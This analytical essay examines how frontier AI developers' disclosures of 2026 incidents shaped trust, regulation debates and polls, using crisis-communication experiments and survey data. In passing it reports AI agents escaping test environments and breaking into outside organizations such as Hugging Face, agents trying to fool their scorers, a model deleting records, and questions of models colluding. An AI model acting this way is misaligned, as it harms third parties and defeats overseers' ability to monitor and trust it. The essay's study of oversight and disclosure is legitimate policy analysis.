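The association eventually added outside checks. In 2002 Responsible Care's vice president told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that it had introduced a new management system and a compulsory security program with third-party verification. From 2005 every member needed outside certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, followed 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found no significant effect on accidents, though accidents are rare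 enough that the study could have missed a modest improvement. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found no discernible average effect on emissions at 821 plants. An auditor can confirm that a firm has the right procedures without showing that they work, and a bad audit changes little if nobody acts on it.

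Nuclear power had a stronger arrangement. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which King and Lenox, citing the scholar Joseph Rees, describe as highly successful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed the institute and could penalize a plant. The institute twice gave the commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear power also had fewer firms and less competition than the chemical industry, so penalties may not fully explain the difference. Frontier AI also has few leading firms, but they compete fiercely.

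### The AI companies' joint response

Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that every frontier developer should act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside each company with employee-like access, then having developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman responded favorably. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

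Amodei worried mainly about catastrophic damage by future agents, not lost sales, so a program that protected only the industry's reputation would fail by his own standard. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Without penalties, the evaluators would resemble Responsible Care's certifiers, but would see far more of a company's daily work.

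Agreements among developers raise an antitrust problem, as agreements among the chemical firms did, because competitors that agree to slow down may also be agreeing to compete less. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could help build its successors, and let the government block risky training. If Congress passed such a law, an evaluator's bad report could have consequences, which would make the system more like nuclear power's than like Responsible Care.

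Axios reported in December that David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that firms bend regulation to their own advantage, for instance by supporting rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. In September, Sacks had told the laboratories to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He preferred product liability, under which injured people can sue, to a system of government approval. In October he attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The draft classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier system, and Sacks warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). This is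 a reasonable objection to a fixed threshold, since more companies will cross it as computing gets cheaper, but Congress could raise the threshold over time.

Advocates of shared rules argue that the least careful firm can harm all the others. Suppose an incident costs five equal developers a total of $500 million because customers lose confidence in them. The developer that caused the incident loses only $100 million, so it has too little incentive to prevent one. Product liability would make it pay the people it injured, but usually not the rivals whose customers lost confidence. Rules that bind every developer can make up for this weak incentive.

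The same rules could also burden newcomers, so Sacks's charge and this argument can both be right. The leading companies' support doesn't show which motive is stronger. Large, well-known firms were also the most likely to join Responsible Care, and they had the most reputation to lose. Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead in the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The terms of a law are better evidence than who supports it, especially whether its penalties apply to the leaders and whether it exempts firms with less dangerous models.

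Shared rules could also reduce the reward for being more careful than the law requires. Amodei writes that some recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and that rival companies took more interest in the practice once those recruits told them why they had chosen Anthropic. This is a form of switching, and it depends on recruits and customers being able to see how companies differ. They could still do so if evaluators published detailed results for each developer, but not if every developer simply received a pass.

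### Evidence that could settle the question for AI

The disclosures of 2026 came too close together to show whether one developer's incident helps or hurts its rivals. By early August, almost no large American rival had a clean public record to study. An incident at a single developer, disclosed weeks apart from any other, would be more informative. The table shows what each effect would do on its own.

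| Measured after the disclosure | Switching | Contagion | Expected regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' customer numbers | Rise | Fall | Little change |
| All developers' customers combined | Little change | Fall | Little change |
| Rivals' share prices | Rise | Fall | Usually fall |

Weekly subscription records would be the most useful data, especially if they tracked individual customers. Researchers could then see whether people canceled a service or just added a second one, and whether those who canceled joined another developer or stopped paying for AI. Insurance might give an earlier sign of contagion, because after Bhopal insurers became reluctant to cover anything involving chemicals, even operations that posed no danger to the public.

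Share prices will become more useful evidence if OpenAI and Anthropic go public. Researchers could then also test the charge of regulatory capture by measuring how share prices move on days when a bill unexpectedly advances. If investors expect the rules mainly to add costs, the leading developers' shares should fall. If they expect the rules to keep out newcomers, those shares should rise while the value of smaller AI companies falls.

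## How timing, wording and source change a disclosure's effect

A developer that learns from its logs that its model broke into a system can choose whether to disclose the event before anyone else does, what to call it, and whether to let outsiders check its account. Researchers have tested these choices in experiments, mostly with invented people and companies, and some of the results suggest that honesty doesn't always benefit whoever discloses.

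### Speaking first

Crisis researchers call a firm's announcement of its own failure "stealing thunder". The idea comes from the courtroom, where a lawyer may reveal a weakness in a client's case before the other side does. In 1993, Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle found that people judging a trial were less likely to consider a defendant guilty if the defense brought up the damaging evidence first. In 2005, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that an organization was more credible if it announced its own crisis than if another party did, and that people who found the organization more credible also considered the crisis less severe.

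Claeys and Cauberghe (2012) tested whether a company that reveals its own problem first also needs to apologize. Their 137 participants, Dutch-speaking Belgians recruited by email with an average age of 34, read about fraud at an invented computer hardware company. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud. The company then either gave only the facts or also apologized. The table shows how credible participants found the company, on a scale from 1 to 7.

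| Who revealed the fraud | Facts only | Facts and an apology |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 3.29 | 3.41 |
| The public prosecutor | 2.58 | 3.41 |

Speaking first helped a company that gave only the facts, but it made no difference to one that apologized. A firm whose lawyers advise against apologizing, because plaintiffs could use the apology in court, may therefore be able to use an early factual announcement as a substitute. But the evidence is thin, since each average comes from roughly 34 people and a pattern this strong would arise by chance about 6 times in 100. All four averages are also below the midpoint of the scale, so speaking first did not make the company popular.

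One explanation for the benefit is that people value information more when it is scarce. Claeys also tracked eye movements and found that readers spent less time on a critical news report if the firm had already disclosed the same facts.

The benefit of self-disclosure depends on the firm and the kind of crisis. *Softening the blow* (2014) found that it helped companies with a poor reputation but made no difference to those with a good one. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure* found an advantage when a brand had done something immoral, but none when its product was harmful. A misconfigured test is closer to a faulty product than to fraud, so a developer with a good reputation for safety may gain little by disclosing one itself. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) also found that self-disclosure was effective when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was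 meant to persuade them.

Firms can also improve a confession by explaining why they are confessing or how they found the problem. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments about an invented doctor or politician named Brian. In the main one, 201 Canadian students read that Brian, a politician who opposed corruption, had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Either an oversight committee revealed this or Brian did. In some versions, Brian also explained why he was confessing or how his team had discovered the donation. Across all six experiments, both explanations made him seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert, even though they revealed nothing more about the offense.

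Anthropic's July post included this kind of information, explaining what had prompted the review and how staff had searched the test records. But Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues warn that such details help only if they are flattering. Google, for example, could not have gained much by explaining that it was disclosing its three intrusions because a newspaper had asked about them.

A more basic limit of the experiments is that they compare firms that disclose an incident with firms that someone else exposes, and leave out the possibility that nobody finds out. Suppose a firm would lose an amount L if exposed and a fraction r of that if it disclosed the incident itself. If the probability of exposure is p, the expected loss from staying silent is p × L, so disclosure leads to a smaller loss only when p is greater than r. For example, if the loss from disclosure is 70 percent of the loss from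 exposure, a firm that cares only about its own losses will stay silent unless it thinks exposure is more than 70 percent likely.

In the first half of 2026, developers had reason to think an undisclosed incident was unlikely to be exposed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. By September, outside researchers were tracing agents' activity themselves, which made staying silent riskier. Reporting rules can add to that risk by penalizing silence.

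### When the victim speaks first

The order of events in July 2026 doesn't match either condition in these experiments. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI named its own models as the attackers on July 21, a day after it had made the connection. Under the usual definition, a firm steals thunder only if it reveals its crisis before the media or other interested parties discover it. OpenAI was too late for that, but it was the first to announce who had caused the harm. In the experiments, the prosecutor or committee reveals the harm and who caused it at the same time, so the results can't show how much credit OpenAI earned by coming forward.

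Whatever credit OpenAI received, it still faced criticism. Three days later, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later left, asked for a detailed transcript and wanted to know whether the top-level agent had known about the hacking. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that the company was still investigating.

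Crisis managers often hold back details because early information may turn out to be wrong. Yet Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite experiments by Nguyen and others in which more specific confessions helped a wrongdoer's reputation more. A firm that speaks early has to choose between a vague account that frustrates people and a specific one that it may have to correct.

Corrections can hurt a firm because each one is news, which reminds people of the incident and gives journalists another entry for their lists. Each one also makes people doubt the rest of the account. As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a firm plays down its incidents. A firm that does so has a 60 percent chance of later having to admit that things were worse, compared with 20 percent for a candid firm. One such admission triples the odds that the firm plays things down,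 which raises the observer's belief to 43 percent, and a second raises it to 69 percent. If the firm had waited a few weeks and published a complete account, it would have faced one round of bad news and had nothing to correct.

Anthropic's July post did not mention one break-in or the records that Opus 4.7 had deleted. A reader could fairly conclude that Anthropic had either published before it knew enough or described its own conduct too favorably.

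Waiting is also risky because someone else may publish first, as happened to Google. A firm can instead publish early and say which records it has not yet searched. Observers should then expect corrections even from a candid firm. If a candid firm that publishes early has a 50 percent chance of later having to report something worse, one correction raises an observer's belief that the firm is not candid only from 20 to 23 percent.

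### Denial, excuse and apology

A firm that denies an accusation says it is untrue. A firm that offers an excuse admits the event but limits its own responsibility, for example by blaming a contractor. A firm that apologizes accepts responsibility and expresses regret.

The best-known comparison of apology and denial concerns a person rather than a firm. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) showed 200 students a video of an accountant interviewing for a job. The interviewer mentioned a rumor that she had understated a client's income on a tax return, in one version because she did not know the tax rules well enough and in the other on purpose. She either apologized and promised that it would not happen again, or denied responsibility and blamed office politics. An apology generally did more to restore students' trust when the charge was ignorance, while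 a denial did more when the charge was dishonesty.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to differences in how people judge ability and honesty. Capable people sometimes fail, so one failure is weak evidence of incompetence, and someone who apologizes for it admits little and promises to improve. But people assume that an honest person never cheats, so anyone who apologizes for cheating confirms a lasting flaw. Later good behavior does little to change that impression, since dishonest people also behave well when it suits them.

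A second experiment, with 444 students, added a ruling by the state accountancy board that found the accountant innocent or guilty. When the board found her guilty, students generally trusted her more if she had apologized than if she had denied the charge. But when the charge was dishonesty, on most measures they trusted her almost as much after a false denial as after an apology. Kim and colleagues call it irrational to punish liars so little and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

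The result seems to extend to companies. Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017), in *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, gave 282 students in Sweden news articles about an invented energy company accused of bribing officials abroad. Even when the articles included hidden-camera footage of a bribe, students still saw the company as more honest and caring if it denied the charge than if it apologized. The researchers had expected denial to fail in that case. Students were about equally willing to rely on the company either way.

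These findings don't show that guilty firms should lie. Lying is unethical, and both studies measured trust within minutes, before a court case or a leaked document could have changed anyone's mind. In the bribery experiment, an apology also confirmed guilt, so students were comparing a company that had certainly paid bribes with one that had probably paid them. Denying an intrusion would be riskier for a developer than denial was for the accountant or the energy company, because the victim may have its own logs. Even the better response only partly repaired trust, and the accountant's ratings generally stayed below those that a separate group had given her before hearing the accusation.

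People can see the same AI incident as incompetence or dishonesty, just as they could with the accountant's incorrect return, which was identical in every version. Meta attributed its break-in to a contractor's error, an excuse that made the incident a matter of competence. Such an excuse can be accurate, but it doesn't answer a charge of concealment. Australia's prime minister objected to how long OpenAI took to come forward about the Medicare portal, and an apology for the agent's behavior would not have addressed that.

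### Competing names for the 2026 incidents

Firms, experts and journalists described the incidents in at least four ways. The most reassuring is that the tests were misconfigured. O'Brien (2026), in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, attributes the breakouts to "evaluation flaws, not rogue models". This is accurate for the open internet connections in the tests that involved Irregular. It fits the Hugging Face case poorly, because the agents there found their own way out through an unknown software flaw, and it doesn't fit the Medicare case at all, because that agent was doing health research. Even in the tests with an open connection, the mistake explains how a model could reach a real company but not why the model attacked it.

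The phrase "rogue model" emphasizes a fact that the misconfiguration story leaves out, that nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. But it also suggests a machine with hostile aims of its own, whereas most of the agents were stuck on test problems and were trying to fool the scorer. And it draws attention away from the people who gave the models hacking tasks and switched off their safeguards. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that this was not a case of "AI going rogue on its own" and that it happened only because the guardrails were off. That is too strong as a general explanation, since the Medicare agent had no hacking task.

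A warning shot is a minor incident that people treat as notice of a worse one. OpenAI's spokesperson came close to this reading by calling the breach "an important moment for AI safety". So did Michele Catasta of the software company Replit, who told Forlini that the industry should prepare for such events to become much more common. The term fits the breach in that it mattered more as a signal than for the harm it did. But the term also implies that worse is coming, and the cluster of disclosures in 2026 was poor evidence of a rising trend. The metaphor is also misleading because someone who fires a warning shot aims to miss, while the agents' limited damage was partly luck.

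The most cynical reading is that the disclosures were advertisements. Konstantinos Gkoutzis of Imperial College London told Xinhua that OpenAI's warning about its unreleased model's hacking ability "conveniently serves as an ad for it". Earlier in the year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. Developers do sell cybersecurity products, and an account of a successful attack shows customers what a model can do. Xinhua, which devoted a section to these suspicions, has its own reasons to publicize them, since it is the state news agency of China, America's main rival in AI.

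A motive to boast doesn't show that the events were exaggerated. Hugging Face reported the attack before OpenAI did, and outside investigators later examined it. The fall disclosures also count against the theory that developers disclose incidents as advertising. If break-ins made good publicity, Google would not have kept quiet about three of them for two months, and OpenAI would have announced the RubyGems attack itself. The suspicion can still hurt developers when it is wrong. If self-disclosure works best when people don't notice an attempt to persuade them, developers known for dramatic claims about their models will get less credit for disclosing incidents.

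### Counts and rates

Developers can also choose whether to report a count or a rate. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. AISI found 19 out-of-bounds actions in 10 of its 122 runs, so about 8 percent of the runs had at least one. AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times Anthropic's, although both sets of results include Mythos 5.

Much of the gap comes from what each organization counted. Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations, while AISI counted any action outside the test's limits, including failed attempts. AISI had also left internet access on and was testing the most its models could do, whereas most of Anthropic's runs may have given the model no reason to look online. Customers can't use either figure to estimate how often an ordinary agent will misbehave.

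Widening a search can lower the reported incident rate even when it finds more incidents. After its wider search, Anthropic had found four break-ins among about 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million. The rate looks far better than before because the search added one incident but many more transcripts, most of which had little chance of containing a break-in. Dividing by the number of runs in which a model could have reached someone else's system would be more informative.

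Even a well-chosen rate doesn't show how many incidents occurred. At one break-in per 47,000 runs, a developer that carries out a million similar tests a year should expect about 21. But without the rate, readers can't tell whether 21 break-ins came from a careful developer that tests constantly or a careless one that seldom tests. They need both numbers and some description of the harm, since a failed login and a deleted database each count as one incident.

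### Abstract danger and a real example

Before the incidents, warnings about catastrophic AI persuaded relatively few people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) tested 18 short messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Respondents saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, repeating this 15 times with different sets. Having to choose kept them from rating everything highly. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about human extinction came last.

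The researchers want the public to demand AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. They think messages about extinction did poorly partly because people are reluctant to think about death, and partly because people have no personal experience to connect it with, but the survey tested neither explanation. The survey ranked messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked theme could still have persuaded people to some extent. It also didn't require anyone to act, for example by signing a petition or calling a politician. Concrete messages didn't always do well. A personal story about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme.

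The Hugging Face breach provided the kind of real example that had been missing. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that the message-testing firm held on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In July, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which convinced liberals fairly well but did not convince conservatives. In August, the script told the story of the breach instead. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that many participants, most of whom had never heard of the breach, were horrified.

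This evidence is suggestive but weak. Engagious does not report the number of participants, a sponsor, or scores for the two scripts. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as replacing the argument that AI makes people dumber with the argument that it is dehumanizing. The August script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, which may have made it easier to accept. Any of these changes could have contributed to the difference.

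The August script described a model that escaped, hacked others and engaged in deception, which is close to the "rogue model" account. Engagious did not test how people would have reacted to the same breach described as a misconfigured test or an advertisement, so it is unclear how much a developer's wording might reduce the effect.

### Who investigates

A firm knows more about its own incident than anyone else, but it has the most to lose from a damaging report. Independent investigators can make a report more believable only if they have enough access to find what the firm would rather leave out.

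In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent federal agency separate from the FAA, investigates accidents and recommends changes. It decides what to examine and can demand records and testimony. Manufacturers and airlines usually take part because the board needs their technical knowledge, but the board writes the findings. It cannot fine anyone or order an aircraft out of service. Its full reports often take a year or more, but it can release important facts much sooner. Three days after the Alaska Airlines door plug blew out, the board announced that it had not recovered the bolts and did not yet know whether they had been in place. Its preliminary report a month later found that they had been missing.

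Staff of METR and Redwood Research investigated OpenAI faster, but under much tighter limits. Their inquiry concentrated on one week in July and excluded the earlier training episodes, and OpenAI could redact the text. Under the same limits, investigators of the 737 MAX crashes could have described the Ethiopian Airlines crash in detail without asking what Boeing had known after the earlier Lion Air crash.

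The inquiry was still more credible than a report by OpenAI alone would have been. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, had publicly questioned the company. On July 24, Forlini reported that Greenblatt had posted 13 points for OpenAI to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. People are more likely to believe an investigator who has already asked awkward questions in public. The inquiry also found that about 700 agents joined the attack, a number missing from OpenAI's own report. That finding is better evidence of independence than any investigator's background.

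The source of an accusation matters in experiments. Fuoli and colleagues cite work by Griffin and others in which bad news did less harm to a company's image when it came from a source with little credibility. Reassurance from such a source probably has less effect too, so a developer that wants people to believe its reassurances has a reason to let credible outsiders look for problems.

### Accepting a monitor

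Economists use the term "hostage posting" for pledging something valuable that one will lose by misbehaving. A company posts a hostage if it lets outsiders inspect its factory and promises to close it if they find any deception. This gives the company more to lose by cheating. If the company volunteers, people may also learn something about its character, because a firm that planned to cheat would be less willing to take the risk.

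Nakayachi and Watabe (2005), in *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events*, separated these two effects in experiments with Japanese students. In one, 307 students read that a well-known fast-food chain had used chicken from Thailand during an outbreak of bird flu there. One group read that the chain had volunteered for surprise inspections by academics and consumer representatives, and promised to close if they found deception. A second read that it had accepted the same terms after the government and consumer groups demanded them. A third read only that it had changed its supplier. The first two rows of the table show how far ratings on a 1-to-5 scale moved from their level before the news, and the last row shows how willing students were to eat there afterward.

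| Measure | Volunteered | Accepted on demand | No monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in trust in its motives | −0.02 | −0.70 | −0.86 |
| Change in trust in its ability | −0.12 | −0.37 | −0.45 |
| Willingness to eat there | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.33 |

Volunteering for monitoring restored trust in the chain's motives almost completely, but the same monitoring restored little of that trust when others had demanded it. In an earlier experiment about a recall of electric pianos, volunteering also led to more trust. In a third experiment, 43 students played a game with real money against a partner who left a wallet and phone as security. After the partner took these back, students handed over more money if the partner had offered the items than if the experimenter had asked for them.

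None of these experiments included an apology, so they don't directly show that monitoring repairs trust better than words. The comparison with Kim and colleagues' study, in which an accountant recovered only part of the trust she had lost, is merely suggestive because the people, offenses and measures all differed. The inspectors in the stories found nothing wrong and eventually disbanded, whereas inspectors at an AI developer might well find something. Volunteering also made more difference to students who had liked the company beforehand, so it may do little to win over a developer's critics. Slovic's research on nuclear plants supports the general idea, however. As Nakayachi and Watabe point out, the only good news in his study that substantially affected trust was a local board with legal power to shut the plant.

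By this standard, a training pause is an incomplete hostage. It delays the developer's work, so it is more convincing than a statement of regret. But outsiders can't easily check what the company has stopped, the company decides when to start again, and it loses nothing further if it resumes too early. A developer that is waiting for chips or has to repair its test environment anyway would also lose little by announcing a pause, so people can't tell from the announcement alone how much a developer values safety.

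OpenAI's suspension of some of its training after the breach was partly a repair of this kind. Anthropic's six-week delay in November looks more voluntary, since Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. But critics had been pressing the company for months, and people who believed it was giving in to them would not have credited it as they did the fast-food chain for volunteering. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's outside review, because prominent researchers were already demanding answers when the company announced on July 24 that external advisers were involved.

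Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access is closer to the factory inspections, because it lets someone else check the company's conduct. It would be closer still if the company agreed in advance to stop training whenever the evaluators reported deception and to let them publish that finding without its approval.

A developer can earn credit for volunteering only before the government requires it of everyone. This gives companies a reason to act early, but it doesn't justify delaying a government requirement. Students were as willing to eat at the restaurant chain when it had accepted inspections on demand as when it had volunteered, and more willing than when there were no inspections. Mandatory monitoring may likewise make people more willing to use AI developers' products, even if their opinion of the developers stays low.

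## What polls showed before and after the 2026 incidents

Only opinion polls can show whether the public's views changed in 2026, because experiments measure how people react to a disclosure that researchers describe to them. Americans were already pessimistic about AI before the summer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that asked about AI in different ways and finds more negative than positive answers in all of them. Four of the five surveys ended before July 21, when OpenAI admitted that its models had attacked Hugging Face.

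### Comparing like with like

Small differences in how a poll asks a question can look like changes in opinion. In a poll from May 9 to 11, YouGov (2026) found that 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Three weeks later, YouGov reported 65 percent. The answers add up to 100 percent in the first poll but only 88 percent in the second, probably because the second let people say they were unsure. Among those who gave an opinion in the second poll, 74 percent thought AI was developing too fast, slightly more than in the first.

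*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent held this view in an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults conducted September 24 to 28, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. Putting YouGov's 71 percent and AP-NORC's 64 percent on the same graph would make it look as if the summer's incidents had reassured people.

Pollsters also recruit respondents in different ways. Roser left out polls that rely on opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3 percent did. YouGov uses an opt-in panel. If a pollster's bias stays about the same between polls, it mostly cancels out when that pollster's results are compared with each other, so the trend can be more reliable than any single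 result.

Chance matters too. If two polls have margins of error m₁ and m₂, the margin for the change between them is:

√(m₁² + m₂²)

Two polls with margins of 3.3 points each therefore give a margin of about 4.7 points for the change.

Three pollsters repeated AI questions often enough in 2026 to be useful here. Quinnipiac University published *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* in March (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and September (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports Reuters/Ipsos results. Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, published *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) and *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on consecutive days in October.

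| Pollster | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March) | 53% (September) |
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI has a negative impact on society | 36% (August) | 39% (September) |
| Navigator | Favorable view of AI | 42% (September) | 46% (October) |
| Navigator | Unfavorable view of AI | 51% (September) | 45% (October) |
| Navigator | Wants more regulation | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October) |
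| Navigator | AI is a top-five priority | 7% (December 2025) | 21% (October) |

The August and September polls were taken after the first disclosures. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison and Navigator's comparison of favorability can therefore show only whether opinion changed during the series of disclosures, not whether it changed from before the series began.

### Concern about AI

Quinnipiac's question is the best test of whether concern rose, because the first poll came four months before the Hugging Face breach. That poll surveyed 1,397 adults from March 19 to 23, with a margin of error of 3.3 points. If the September poll had a similar margin, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 6.7-point fall to a 2.7-point rise. The incidents are therefore unlikely to have caused a large, lasting rise in the share of Americans who expect AI to do more harm than good, unless something else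 lowered that share at the same time.

That share had risen quickly before the summer, from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and then stopped rising. Gallup (2026) found a similar rise on a different question, from 31 percent in 2025 to 39 percent in May 2026, although the figure had been 40 percent in 2023. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life was 50 percent in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*) and 52 percent in June 2026 (Roser). More than a third said they were equally concerned and excited both times, and some of them may have become more worried without changing their answer.

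By contrast, Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 39 percent saw AI as having a negative impact on society, the highest share since it began asking in March. But a 3-point rise would be distinguishable from chance only if each poll had interviewed about 2,000 people, or more if weighting made the results less precise.

In Navigator's polls, AI's net favorability, the favorable share minus the unfavorable share, rose from −9 in September to +1 in October. The October poll ran from the 1st to the 5th, just after the news of the Medicare intrusion and of tens of thousands of cases under investigation. This rise is the strongest evidence against the idea that the disclosures steadily turned people against AI. If each poll interviewed 1,000 people, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about 8 points, so the 10-point rise was probably real, though weighting would make that less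 certain.

Much of the 10-point improvement came from Republicans, whose net favorability fell from +17 in December 2025 to −1 in September, then rose to +15 in October. If Republicans made up 40 percent of the sample, their 16-point rise accounted for 6.4 of the 10 points. Men aged 55 and over followed a similar path, from +10 to −10 and back up to +12. September may therefore have been a brief dip, caused either by alarming news or by an unusual sample.

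Navigator's researchers note that President Trump had held a summit with technology companies a few weeks earlier and argued that they should regulate themselves. Republicans may have followed his lead, but 59 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the order he signed there, which renamed AI "Super Intelligence". The rise could also reflect the good news about AI that many respondents had heard.

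Party differences appear in other polls as well. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. These polls are too far apart to connect the change with the incidents. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in a poll from September 18 to 21. Opposite changes in the two parties can cancel out in a national average, so an unchanged average doesn't show that nobody reacted.

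Even after the incidents, the public was more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity than about agents doing so on their own, by 52 to 33 percent in Quinnipiac's September poll. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans did worry about models harming people on their own, and that they wanted to slow AI development without stopping it. Quinnipiac also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Concern was already high before the summer, with 80 percent at least somewhat concerned about AI in general in March, but the two questions differ too much to show a trend.

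British pollsters also reported growing worry. In September, YouGov published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which linked its poll to a series of public warnings that week, not to the July disclosures. The same month, Ipsos (2026) reported record anxiety about technology in Britain, though technology covers much more than AI. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons were not fans of AI companies. Britain had no midterm elections, so American politics is unlikely to explain the growing worry there, whereas the warnings reached both countries.

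### Trust in AI companies

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 percent who had none. This is the most direct recent measure of trust in the companies, but Quinnipiac's March release has no comparable figure. It does report that 76 percent thought they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever. That figure measures trust in the product, and people can distrust a chatbot's answers for reasons unrelated to how its maker runs tests.

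Gallup had already found in May that Americans were less likely than in earlier years to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Reuters/Ipsos found in September that 73 percent thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. Some or all of the distrust recorded in September may therefore predate the disclosures.

Many people can't have based their distrust on the records of particular executives. Navigator found that 65 percent of Americans were unfamiliar with Sam Altman and 83 percent with Dario Amodei. Most respondents probably took "the leaders of AI companies" to mean Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg or nobody in particular. Among people with an opinion of Altman, more viewed him unfavorably than favorably, and the same was true of Amodei.

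People also kept using AI. In Navigator's October poll, 56 percent of respondents said they used it at least weekly, up seven points from December. That doesn't prove they trust it, since weekly users may still check everything it produces.

### Support for regulation

Support for regulating AI was high and growing before the incidents. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 percent in April 2025 to 74 percent in March 2026. In Navigator's polls, the share who wanted more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026. The polls asked different questions, but the shares rose at nearly the same pace, by five points in eleven months and six points in ten. Navigator's rise could be a continuation of the earlier trend and might have happened without the incidents.

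In October, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans told Navigator they wanted more AI regulation, as did 57 percent of people who loved the technology. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. With support that high, another incident can hardly raise it much. It could still make people hold the view more strongly or accept bigger trade-offs, but a yes-or-no question wouldn't measure either change.

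In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. Trust in technology firms had no significant association with support for regulation, and neither did trust in government or political ideology. People who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive, as were those who knew more about it.

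This helps explain how Americans could view AI more favorably in October than in September and still want more regulation. It also suggests that an incident increases demand for regulation mainly by making AI seem dangerous, and less by making a company seem dishonest. But Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed people only once, in December 2025, and compared those who trusted firms with those who did not, so they did not observe what happens when someone loses trust. They also asked about technology firms in general, and people may react differently to an AI developer with several break-ins on its record.

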